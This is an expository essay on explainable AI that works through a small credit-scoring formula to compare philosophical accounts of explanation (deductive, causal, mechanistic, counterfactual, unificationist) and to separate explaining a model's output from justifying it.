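# Explaining a machine-learning model's predictions: what an explanation is and whether post-hoc methods provide one

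## What can be asked about a model's prediction?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops methods for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a given output. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than a set of rules written by a programmer. Lenders use these models to score loan applications, doctors use them to classify scans, and some American courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. The people affected ask why they got a particular result, as do engineers trying to find the fault when a model fails.

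Programs that explain their own conclusions are older than the field of explainable AI. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A model fitted to data has no hand-written rules to list. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date the field in its present form to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched a programme on the subject and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They report that researchers still disagree on the basic terms. Some treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while others propose distinctions between them.

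### How a function comes out of examples

Suppose a lender has records of past loans. Each record includes facts known when the borrower applied, such as the length of their credit history and the number of late payments, and whether they later repaid or defaulted. Each fact known at the time of application is a feature. The features together make up the input, x, and the later outcome is the label, y. In other tasks, the features may be the words of a text or the pixels of an image, which mean little individually.

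Supervised learning is the search for a function f whose output f(x) comes close to y. The engineers choose a general form for f that contains adjustable numbers, the parameters. In the simplest case f is a weighted sum,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and the parameters are the weights w. They also choose a loss function L, which measures how far a prediction lies from the label. An optimization procedure then adjusts the parameters so as to make the average loss over the n records,

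(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

as small as it can. As Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes the practice, engineers usually hold back part of the data as a test set. A model that predicts accurately on records that played no part in its training generalizes well.

Deep neural networks are made the same way, but with a far more elaborate form for f. They consist of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed activation function and outputs the result. The units are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The arithmetic in any single unit is simple enough to do by hand.

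### Opacity

People nonetheless call such networks black boxes, and they mean more than one thing by it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, adopts a division of opacity into three kinds from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell. One is secrecy, as when a company keeps its code as a trade secret. The owners of COMPAS, a system that produces sentencing recommendations for American courts, have done this. Another is lack of expertise, since a formula that a statistician understands at a glance may mean nothing to the loan applicant it concerns. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, and teaching or a good translation would greatly reduce the lack of expertise.

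Neither helps with the remaining kind, which comes from complexity and affects even the developers. They know how each unit works, how the units connect and which procedure set the weights, and they can print out every weight, but they still cannot usefully say why the network does what it does. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, give two reasons. First, the route from input to output has more steps of calculation than a person could follow in a reasonable time. Second, scientists cannot easily match the activity of the units to anything they recognize in the data, such as an ear in a photograph or a pattern of overspending in a credit file, so even a person who did the whole calculation by hand would gain little insight. Fleisher also worries that even a complete list of what the network tracks might not help much, because the properties on the list could be so intricate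 that they would look arbitrary to us.

Whether a model is opaque therefore depends on who is trying to understand it. Afroogh and colleagues define a black box with separate clauses for developers, scientists who know the subject matter, and lay users.

### Four questions in one word

Räz proposes sorting requests for explanation by their explanandum, the thing to be explained, and their explanans, the thing that explains it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) traces much of the confusion in the field to unclarity about the explanandum, particularly about the difference between the model's prediction and the real quantity it predicts. With these distinctions, someone who asks why a model made a prediction may be asking any of four questions: why the model gave this output for this input, why training produced this function, why the function is accurate, or why the world is as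 the model predicts.

The answers to these questions can differ widely, as a medical case shows. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) recounts work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described a model that predicted a patient's probability of dying from pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma.

Why did a particular asthmatic patient get a low score? Because the patient's record lists asthma, and in this function asthma lowers the output. That answer needs only facts about the function and the input, with no medicine and no history. Most XAI methods address this question, and it can be narrowed further, for instance to why the patient got this score as opposed to a higher one. (Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation has such a contrast in it.)

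One can ask why training produced a function in which asthma lowers the predicted risk. It did so because asthmatic patients in the records had died less often, and the optimization procedure fits whatever regularities the records contain. Answering this kind of question requires the data and some knowledge of the training, and outsiders often have neither. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) lists the obstacles for very large models: the developers may withhold the training data for reasons of privacy, security or ownership, or may have destroyed it, and where the data are available there can be too much to inspect. People are then explaining a model's behaviour without being able to explain how it came to behave that way.

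One can ask why the model was accurate. In this case, it was accurate because the new patients resembled the old ones and received the same kind of care, so the regularity continued to hold. It is much harder to explain why neural networks in general are accurate. They often predict new data well, even though many have so many free parameters, compared with the number of training examples, that one would expect them to fit the accidents of the training set and fail on new data. Räz found several promising proposals in 2024 but no satisfactory answer.

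Asthmatic patients died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. This is a fact about hospitals, and nobody could learn it from the function, however well they understood it. Anyone who mistook an explanation of the model's score for an explanation of why patients survive would conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. If a hospital then used the model to decide who needs urgent care, asthmatic patients would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the predictions would stop being accurate.

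A developer usually wants to know how inputs turn into outputs, while a person subject to a decision is more likely to want to know why it went the way it did. The inner workings may still be relevant to that person. Räz points out that somebody with no interest in the training procedure for its own sake may still get a better explanation of an output from an account that draws on it. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) observes that different techniques can answer structurally different questions, yet the usual software requires users to pick a technique before they get any explanation. Users therefore have to know which question they are asking in order to choose.

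### Kinds of answer

One way to avoid the opacity that comes from complexity is to build an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough for people to read. Examples include a short list of rules, a small decision tree, and a weighted sum of a few familiar features. The other way is to leave the opaque model as it is and run a separate procedure on it after training. This produces a post-hoc explanation, which may be a list of scores for the features, a simpler model that imitates the original, or a statement of a change to the input that would have altered the output.

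Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses the notation e(f(x)) for a local explanation and e(f) for a global one, where f is the model, x is an input and e is the explanation method. For an inherently interpretable model, e = f because the model is its own explanation.

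The contrast between reading a model and explaining it afterwards goes back in large part to Lipton, whose paper was a complaint as much as a classification. Researchers were advertising their models as interpretable, he argued, without saying what they meant. He put the meanings he found under two headings, transparency and post-hoc interpretation. Transparency could apply at three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
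- Decomposability: every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

He classed verbal explanations, visualizations, local approximations and comparisons with similar cases as post-hoc interpretation. He noted that humans can be interpreted only in this way. Nobody can inspect the mechanism by which a colleague reached a decision, and the process that produces a decision may be distinct from the one that produces its explanation.

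Lipton did not think that a model's type determines whether it is transparent. A weighted sum with thousands of terms is not simulatable, and a small neural network might be easier to understand than a large decision tree. Even a single weight can mislead, since in a model of flu risk the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. He also allowed that the boundary between his two headings was not absolute. Later writers have used "transparent" in other senses, sometimes just for systems whose code is public. The most important sense for explanation is that the relevant people can know how a model reaches its outputs. Even that may leave the question about training unanswered, since someone can have full access to a model's structure without knowing how it came about.

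Unlike the explanation given by an inherently interpretable model, a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent the model, so we also have to ask how accurate it is. This accuracy is usually called faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. Lipton's paper gives an example of how the two can differ. Researchers trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to put the strategy into words, and they rewarded the second for matching explanations that human players had given. This training favours sentences that sound like a player's reasons, but those sentences may not describe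 how the first model chose its actions.

### A loan denial

Shanklin and colleagues use a small credit example that is useful for keeping these distinctions apart. A lender's model adds points to a risk score for four marks on an applicant's file: a short credit history (H), high utilization, meaning that the applicant is using a large share of the available credit (U), delinquency, meaning missed or late payments (D), and many recent inquiries by other lenders (I). Delinquency adds 3 points and inquiries add 2.5, each regardless of the rest of the file. Short history and high utilization add 4 points, but only when they occur together. If each letter stands for 1 when the mark is present and 0 when it is absent, the score is

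s = 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × I.

The points are in units of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The score s is the difference between an applicant's log-odds and those of an applicant with none of the four marks. Suppose the lender denies every application with a score above 6. This threshold is not in the paper's example and is added here for illustration.

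For an applicant with all four marks, H × U is 1, so the pair contributes 4. Delinquency brings the score to 7 and inquiries bring it to 9.5, and the lender denies the loan. If the file had shown only a short history or only high utilization, H × U would have been 0 and the pair would have added nothing.

This model is about as readable as a model can be. The formula is a global explanation, and the sum 4 + 3 + 2.5 is a local one. Both are faithful because they are what the model computes, though the formula does not explain why training settled on 3 points for delinquency. American law requires a lender who turns down an applicant to state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A letter citing the applicant's income might be plausible, but it would be unfaithful because income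 is not in the formula. If the letter has room for only two reasons, the lender has to choose two of the four marks. That choice is hard because 4 of the 9.5 points belong to a pair of marks, neither of which adds anything without the other. It is therefore not obvious which factor mattered most, even though every number is visible.

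## What is an explanation, and which philosophical accounts fit a learned model?

As the credit example suggests, we can know all the facts about a case without knowing what explains it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what else an explanation needs. They mostly had physics and biology in mind, and some began applying their accounts to trained models only in the last few years.

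### Deduction from laws

The modern discussion starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, in which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) consider a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips before it rises because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms, and it expands more than glass does. This explanation combines facts about the case (a glass tube, hot water) with general laws about how materials expand and conduct heat, from which one can deduce that the mercury will dip and then rise.

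Hempel and Oppenheim took this to be the basic pattern of scientific explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain at least one general law that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. Such an explanation could also have served as a prediction if someone had put it together before the event.

The credit denial fits the pattern if we treat the lender's formula as a law. The formula and the four marks entail a score of 9.5, which is above the threshold of 6. A letter that mentions only high utilization would be incomplete. Hempel and Oppenheim think it is similarly incomplete to explain a car's overturning by saying that a tyre burst, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. A post-hoc method could fill the gap by finding a rule, such as "the model denies every applicant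 with a short history, high utilization and a delinquency". That rule holds for this model without exception, and together with the applicant's file it entails the denial. A rule that holds for most files would suit Hempel's later statistical version, in which the explanans only has to make the explanandum highly probable.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) uses a flagpole to illustrate two well-known problems with this account. We can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The second problem is that the deduction stays valid if we add an irrelevant remark about the weather to the premises. Both problems arise with the credit model. No other combination of marks adds up to 9.5, so the score entails that the applicant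 has missed payments, but it hardly explains why. And the deduction of the denial stays valid if we add the applicant's income to the premises, although the model ignores income.

Neural networks raise a further problem. Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a network of ten million weights. The denial then follows by arithmetic from the weights and the applicant's file. These premises are true, anyone with a computer can check them, and anyone who had them beforehand could have predicted the denial perfectly. Yet few people who received a printout of them would feel that they had been given an explanation. Either the account leaves something out, or an explanation need not help anyone understand.

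### Causes and mechanisms

Wesley Salmon (1984) thought the account left out causation. In his view, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. That structure consists of causal processes, which carry their own form, or a change made to it, continuously through space and time, and interactions, in which these processes meet and alter each other. A moving particle is a causal process, unlike a moving shadow. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of noise cancellation, in which one sound wave meets another that is its inverse. Taken literally, an explanation of the credit denial in this style would trace electrical currents through the lender's computer. Applicants do not want such an explanation, and the usual post-hoc methods do not provide one.

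The newer mechanists' account is easier to apply. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that we explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it and what those parts do, without gaps, from the initial set-up to the end state. Textbooks explain protein synthesis this way, with parts such as ribosomes and messenger RNA and activities such as binding and release. In the credit model, one step checks whether short history and high utilization occur together, others add points, and the last compares the total with the threshold. A post-hoc method could give this kind of explanation by identifying what groups of units in a network do. A list of feature scores leaves out everything between the input and the output, so it could not explain a prediction in this way.

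Deciding how much detail to include is hard. Craver and David Kaplan, whom Buijsman (2023) quotes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, would include only details that make a causal difference between the phenomenon and some specified alternative. In a network, nearly every weight may make some difference. Buijsman suggests describing the mechanism more coarsely, in terms of the training data, the number of layers and the training settings. This keeps the description short, but it mostly explains why training produced this function rather than the score the applicant asked about.

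### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) keeps causes but drops the demand for continuous physical processes. For Woodward, explanations answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change from outside that overrides whatever usually determines X and can affect Y only by way of X. To explain why Y has the value y, one needs a generalization G that relates X to Y, and the fact that X has the value x. Woodward's minimal conditions are that:

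- G and the statement about X are at least approximately true;
- according to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x;
- some intervention that sets X to a different value x′ would give Y a different value y′, and G gets y′ right.

This deals with the flagpole. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, whereas nobody can make the pole taller by tampering with the shadow. Income drops out of the credit explanation, because changing it would leave the score where it was. What remains is information like this:

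| Change to the applicant's file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | Denial |
| No recent inquiries | 7 | Denial |
| No delinquency | 6.5 | Denial |
| No high utilization | 5.5 | Approval |
| No short history | 5.5 | Approval |
| No delinquency and no recent inquiries | 4 | Approval |

Short history and high utilization stand out more here than in the sum 4 + 3 + 2.5 because removing either one is enough for approval, which isn't true of the delinquency or the inquiries alone.

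A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant one row of the table. Buijsman points out that this is less than Woodward asks for, since a single case doesn't include the generalization that would cover others. Feature attributions can mislead the applicant about the effect of a change. Suppose a list divides the pair's 4 points equally, 2 for short history and 2 for high utilization. An applicant who reads it would expect to save 2 points by paying down the debt, but would save 4. A surrogate model fitted near the applicant's file comes closest to what Woodward wants, provided it correctly predicts what happens when the input changes.

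However, the printout of the network's weights also meets Woodward's minimal conditions. It determines the right output for every possible change to the input, but readers would have to run the network to find out what any of those outputs are.

### Contrast and context

Which what-if questions matter depends on what the person wants to know. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) argued that when we ask why something happened, we are asking why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another (the foil). He once asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said that he was full. That may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate.

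The recent inquiries explain why the credit applicant's score was 9.5 and not 7. They are a poor explanation of why the lender denied the loan instead of approving it, because the lender would have denied it without them. Buijsman complained in 2023 that explanation tools gave users no way to state a foil, the alternative to which they want the actual outcome compared. A counterfactual explanation at least has a built-in foil, which is the outcome the applicant did not get.

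Räz denies that every explanation is contrastive. When a model is as simple as the credit formula, describing the whole function answers the open question of why an applicant got this score, and all the contrastive answers follow from that description. He also thinks that a foil can exclude what needs explaining. Someone who asks which change to the file would have secured the loan takes the model for granted. It may be better to ask why the lender used this model rather than another that might have approved the application.

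Bas van Fraassen went further in 1980 and made context part of what an explanation is, calling explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". On this view, an engineer looking for a fault and an applicant who plans to reapply may need different explanations of the same denial, and a type of post-hoc output that is useless to one may help the other. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that this leaves too much to context, including which kinds of facts can count as an answer. Räz takes a middle position that seems right for models. The asker's interests determine the question, but if the question is which nearby inputs would have flipped the decision, only facts about the function can answer it.

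### Unification

In his own account, from 1989, Kitcher argued that science explains by deriving many facts from few patterns of argument, and he gave no special place to causes or foils. Newton's laws, for instance, let physicists derive the motion of planets and of falling stones in the same way. A pattern, in Kitcher's sense, consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling them, and a specification of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. The lender's pattern might be: applicant A has marks M; marks M add up to s; s is above 6; so the lender denies A's application. Every denial the lender issues fits this pattern, which explains the applicant's denial by showing that it is like the others. The post-hoc output closest to such a pattern is a global surrogate, such as a decision tree that reproduces a network's outputs over all inputs.

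*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a reason not to expect much unification from complex systems. A generalization about such a system often holds only under particular conditions, so a single general pattern covers less. Even the credit model has an example of this in its paired marks. A network may contain a vast number of these dependencies on conditions, and a pattern that included them all would not simplify anything.

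### Do the older accounts carry over to networks?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that four accounts of explanation (deduction from laws, its statistical version, Salmon's causal processes and the new mechanists' account) apply to neural networks as they would to anything else that scientists study. Their main argument is that complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation. Replacing one law in a deductive explanation with many laws that jointly entail it makes the explanation harder to follow, but the conclusion still follows from laws, so it is still an explanation. They argue that the same holds for the other accounts, so added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable, though it can make the explanation harder to understand. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation. On this view, the printout of the weights does explain the denial. People who find it useless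 want what Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

The argument establishes that an explanation is still an explanation when it gets longer, but not that the printout was one in the first place. Yunus Prasetya also objected in 2022 that the argument left out Kitcher's account, under which networks are not explainable and the indefeasibility thesis is false. Erasmus and Brunet defended the thesis the same year in *Interpretability and Unification*.

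Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects all four applications. Hempel insisted that laws are general and that a summary of finitely many particular facts is not a law. Páez argues that a description of a trained model is such a summary, since it lists the weights in one artefact built for one purpose. Salmon's account does not apply because the units of a network exchange numbers, and talk of neurons and synapses is only an analogy. Currents flow in the hardware, but each run may use different physical components. The new mechanists also require parts that exist in space and time. Erasmus and colleagues use the statistical version of Hempel's account to explain why a model is usually accurate, which is different from explaining why it gave a particular output.

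Páez also argues that nobody can state true premises about a network's weights, since many different settings would predict equally well. This seems mistaken, because the developers can read off the setting that training arrived at, even if the training data do not single it out. The objection about laws is better, though its force depends on how strictly one defines a law. The credit formula covers every applicant, including future ones, but only while the lender keeps using it. Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network amounts to a law, and they add that citing its whole configuration has little to do with how researchers in the field explain a model.

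Woodward's account requires neither laws of nature nor continuous physical processes, and Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not use it. They had set it aside because Woodward favours deeper or more satisfying explanations, and they did not want depth or satisfaction to decide what is explainable. Watson (2021), whose doctoral thesis *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* examines what makes an explanation of a prediction satisfactory, developed a formal framework with Luciano Floridi that draws on Woodward. In 2022, Buijsman based a definition of explanation on Woodward's account and argued that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalization.

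### Causes or mathematics?

Woodward wrote about causes, and it is not obvious that a model contains any. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that, strictly speaking, it does not. A model is a mathematical function, and people who ask about its outputs want to know about that function. Mathematical relations are not causal, so 4 + 3 + 2.5 equals 9.5 but does not cause it. A model is also software, which is distinct from the events in any particular computer, such as the currents in a chip that cause one another. One program can run on many machines, and if a machine departs from what the program specifies, we conclude that the machine has malfunctioned.

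Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of Woodward's framework but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, that is, the output would have been different had the input been different. Woodward's conditions on interventions carry over, since setting an input to a new value overrides whatever determined it before, and the change can reach the output only through the function. We can usually test a counterfactual about a model by running it on another input. Counterfactuals in pure mathematics are more awkward, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5, and some philosophers appeal to impossible worlds to make sense of them. A model's outputs also depend counterfactually on how it was trained. For example, some face-recognition systems were far less accurate for people with dark skin, and developers greatly reduced the gap by making the training data more representative.

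But giving up causation brings back the flagpole problem. Causes run in one direction, while one can often solve an equation in either direction. A score of 9.5 determines the four marks just as the four marks determine the score. Some philosophers reply that dependence from output to input is usually indeterminate, since many inputs can give the same output. For example, a score of 5.5 is compatible with three combinations of history and utilization. Buijsman, following Marc Lange, does not think this reply is enough. The indeterminacy tends to disappear once one describes the situation in enough detail, and counterfactual methods are designed to calculate the nearest input that would have given a chosen output.

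His own reply is that programs have an order. The data must exist before training starts, and the program calculates the score from the marks, not the other way around. If somebody overwrote the score during a run, the file would not change.

This gives the right answer for the denial. But it may not keep causation out, because Buijsman allows that the direction may come from the causal order of events in any machine that runs the program. He also admits that the reply does not cover every explanation of a model's behaviour. For example, a theorem from 2016 explains why lenders keep running into trade-offs between three common definitions of fairness, because it shows that no risk score can satisfy all three at once outside special cases. The theorem does not describe a procedure with ordered steps. Buijsman concludes that the direction of non-causal explanations has more than one source.

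Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that the field's questions are causal and sorts them into six: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate the data, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a specific decision, and why the decision would have differed with another input. He argues that answering them requires a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its causes, together with a probability distribution over outside influences. Karimi proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely, and that anyone with a different causal model would get at least one answer wrong.

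Karimi's proofs give his claim limited support. He defines an accurate and complete answer as the one the true causal model gives, so sufficiency is nearly built in. The proof of necessity assumes that any two causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. He presents the results as an ideal for researchers to approximate, and concedes that inferring causal models from data is very hard.

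For the credit denial, the equation is the lender's formula. Buijsman could use it the same way, and would deny only that it describes causes. The two therefore agree about what the score would have been with a different file. Causation matters more when someone has to act in the world to change the file. An applicant who takes out a new loan to pay off a credit card may lower the utilization and add another inquiry, and nobody could learn that from the formula.

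### Understanding first

Páez draws a more radical conclusion from the failure of the older accounts, which is that researchers should give up trying to define explanation and ask whether their methods help people understand. Knowing a cause is not enough for understanding. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming and have no idea how. For Páez, people understand a model if they can do things with it successfully, such as work out what it would do with other inputs, repair it or game it. Researchers can test for such abilities, and the standard can vary with the person and the purpose.

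By this criterion, Páez prefers simple global surrogates to local methods. A person with a short decision tree can follow the branches that the applicant's file did not take, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows how to change the output but not why it changes. Surrogates are never entirely true of the model they imitate, but Páez thinks they can be true enough, as other idealized models in science are.

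This is closer to Woodward's account than it sounds. Woodward requires an explanation to contain answers to what-if questions, and Páez requires that people can get those answers out, which they cannot do with the printout. But success in use may last only as long as conditions do not change. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give a historical example. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration, but the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century. People had boiled the juice or kept it in copper, and nobody understood why that mattered until chemists identified vitamin C. A surrogate that predicts a lender's decisions from postcodes could fail in the same way if the lender's model uses payment history.

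### Shared tests

Boge and Mosig do not expect each method to match one philosophical account. A heat map over an image might help one scientist find a mechanism and another find a law. Choosing between the accounts would therefore not settle which methods provide explanations, but most of these philosophers would apply some of the same tests to any method.

One requirement for an explanation is truth. Hempel and Oppenheim require strict truth, Woodward accepts approximate truth, and Páez, who gives up strict truth, still wants people to draw correct conclusions about the model. Another requirement is relevance, which the applicant's income does not meet. An explanation should also apply beyond the single case, through a law, a generalization or a pattern of argument, which lets people check it against other inputs. Boge and Mosig insist on such checks because people use these models where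 mistakes have serious consequences, and should hold explanations of them to the standards of science.

The remaining test is whether people can understand the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues would omit this test, but Räz treats it as essential and notes that it conflicts with the demand for truth. A complete history of an output, including all the data and every training step, is true but far too long for anyone to take in, while any shortened version omits or distorts something. In the credit case the conflict hardly arises. The lender can tell the applicant that the file had all four marks, and that the loan would have been approved without the short history or without the high utilization. This explanation is short and true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing one entry in the file.

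## Is knowing how a model reached an output the same as having good reasons for it?

The credit applicant may accept the lender's explanation of the denial and still object to the decision. They may ask why the lender should treat people as a bad risk for using most of their available credit, or why it should count inquiries by other lenders against someone who was only comparing offers. The applicant is then asking for a justification, meaning reasons that support an output as correct or a decision as fair. The sum that leads to 9.5 does not include such reasons.

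Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved somebody to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the transfusion service will test for it. His motive explains his behaviour but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. A model has no motives, but we can similarly separate the features and steps that produced its output from the considerations that would support that output.

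### Each without the other

A rule can be easy to understand and still be a bad rule. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) describes an automated system that the Australian government used to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The system divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would be treated as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had no income. Many people on benefits have seasonal or insecure work, so the system sent many demands for money that wasn't owed. After campaigners publicized the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken, because the explanation of how the debts were calculated revealed that there was no good reason for them.

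Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, public rule for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right medical factors but also unfairly cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People who understood this rule would trust it less.

Justification without explanation is common in medicine. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues argue that people trust such a drug because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, and could trust an opaque model in the same way.

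### Is a good track record enough?

The philosopher Juan Durán developed this idea into a theory with Nico Formanek (2018) and Karin Jongsma (2021). He starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. For example, people trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. In Durán's version for computers, computational reliabilism, the evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, checks that the results are robust, the history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts involved. If this evidence is good, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's classification of a scan without knowing how the model arrived at it. The doctor must still decide what to do for the patient, which is partly a moral question.

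This seems right about belief, but a track record can be hard to apply to the case at hand. Suppose a model has classified 950 of 1,000 past scans correctly, and all 50 errors came from the 100 scans made on one old machine. The model has then been right on 95 per cent of all scans, but on only 50 per cent of those from that machine. Somebody could discover this by breaking down the results by machine, without looking inside the model, but they would first have to suspect the machine. Knowing what the model responds to may raise that suspicion. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly treats opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalizes or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

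Some outputs also have little or no track record. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently from those they cannot. A biopsy can confirm what a model found in a scan, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its record mostly concerns the people it accepted. And no record of repayments could show whether it was fair to count recent inquiries.

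In 2020, Maya Krishnan made a broader case against the demand for transparency. According to the summary in *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri 2021), she argues that "interpretable" has no clear meaning. People define it as "understandable" without saying whether the thing to be understood is the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it. She also argues that people want interpretability mostly as a means to other goals, such as fairness or trustworthiness, and that focusing on it makes them overlook other ways to reach those goals.

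Fleisher answers the first complaint by defining all of these terms by reference to understanding. On these definitions, a system is interpretable if the relevant people can understand it, and explainable if it comes with an explanation that lets them understand why it made a decision. Krishnan could reply that "understand" is vague too. But Fleisher can draw on the considerable philosophical work on what understanding is, and a term can be useful without an exact definition.

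Her second complaint is harder to dismiss. Hiring discrimination is a good test of it, since American regulators look for discrimination in results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, has a rule of thumb that it is a warning sign if an employer hires members of one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If a model accepts 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which anyone with those figures can calculate without looking inside the model. However, as Vredenburgh points out, a troubling pattern leads to a demand that the employer justify its practice, and someone then has to say what the employer was selecting for and why it mattered to the job. The ratio also doesn't show whether any particular woman would have got the job otherwise.

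### Reasons and neurons

Krishnan compares giving a causal account of a network's output to a person explaining their answer with "an account of how their neurons are firing". In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli uses much the same observation to defend post-hoc explanation. People justify what they do by citing beliefs and aims. When a city council bans tall buildings, residents could in principle ask for scans of the councillors' brains during the vote, but it is far more useful for them to hear that the council wants to protect nearby recreation areas and believes the ban will do so.

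Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a human role should face the same standard as the human did, unless there is a special reason for a different one. Brains are at least as opaque as neural networks, so it would be odd to demand a full account of the mechanism only from the machine. He borrows Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player facing a computer does better to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules than to trace its circuits. Zerilli claims that a model's learned generalizations can likewise be described as if they were beliefs, and that this description is often enough for someone who knows the field to judge a decision. He does not claim that a credit model literally believes anything.

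For this to work, the explanation must be brief enough to understand and predict the model's outputs significantly better than chance. It need not be complete or mirror the model's inner workings. If a tool for assessing prisoners linked high risk to Hispanic heritage and to having a sibling with a conviction for union picketing, a prisoner who knew this would have enough to challenge the score in court. Zerilli accepts that engineers who want to repair or improve a model need a deeper explanation. Reviewers may also need one when they find a correlation that nobody can make sense of, since they can know that the model relies on it without knowing whether they should rely on it themselves.

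One piece of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as showing that age and number of previous convictions are enough to predict the scores of a risk tool with 137 variables. The study found instead that a simple model with those two features predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. Two models can each be right about 65 per cent of people and disagree about many individuals, so the simple model might be a poor guide to the score the tool would give a particular prisoner.

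His standard also permits explanations that many people would call false. He considers a risk model that uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race, and a post-hoc explanation in terms of race, which the model does not use as an input. He concedes that this explanation is "in some measure misleading", but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It might well be valuable to a researcher studying discrimination, but it would be useless to a prisoner who wants to find an error in their file.

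One reply to the comparison with people is that we can question a human who gives reasons and hold them to what they said. Suppose the council approves a tower beside a park a month after its ban. Residents can quote the council's own reason back at it and demand a different decision, a better reason, or an account of what changed. But if a model's next output doesn't fit the explanation of its last one, the explanation was wrong. Nothing committed the model to that explanation, and the procedure that generated it had no influence on what the model would do next. Being able to hold a body to its reasons is part of why reasons matter in English administrative law. Vredenburgh quotes a standard textbook on judicial review, according to which reasons guide others on a body's likely future decisions and let an affected person know whether there are grounds for appeal.

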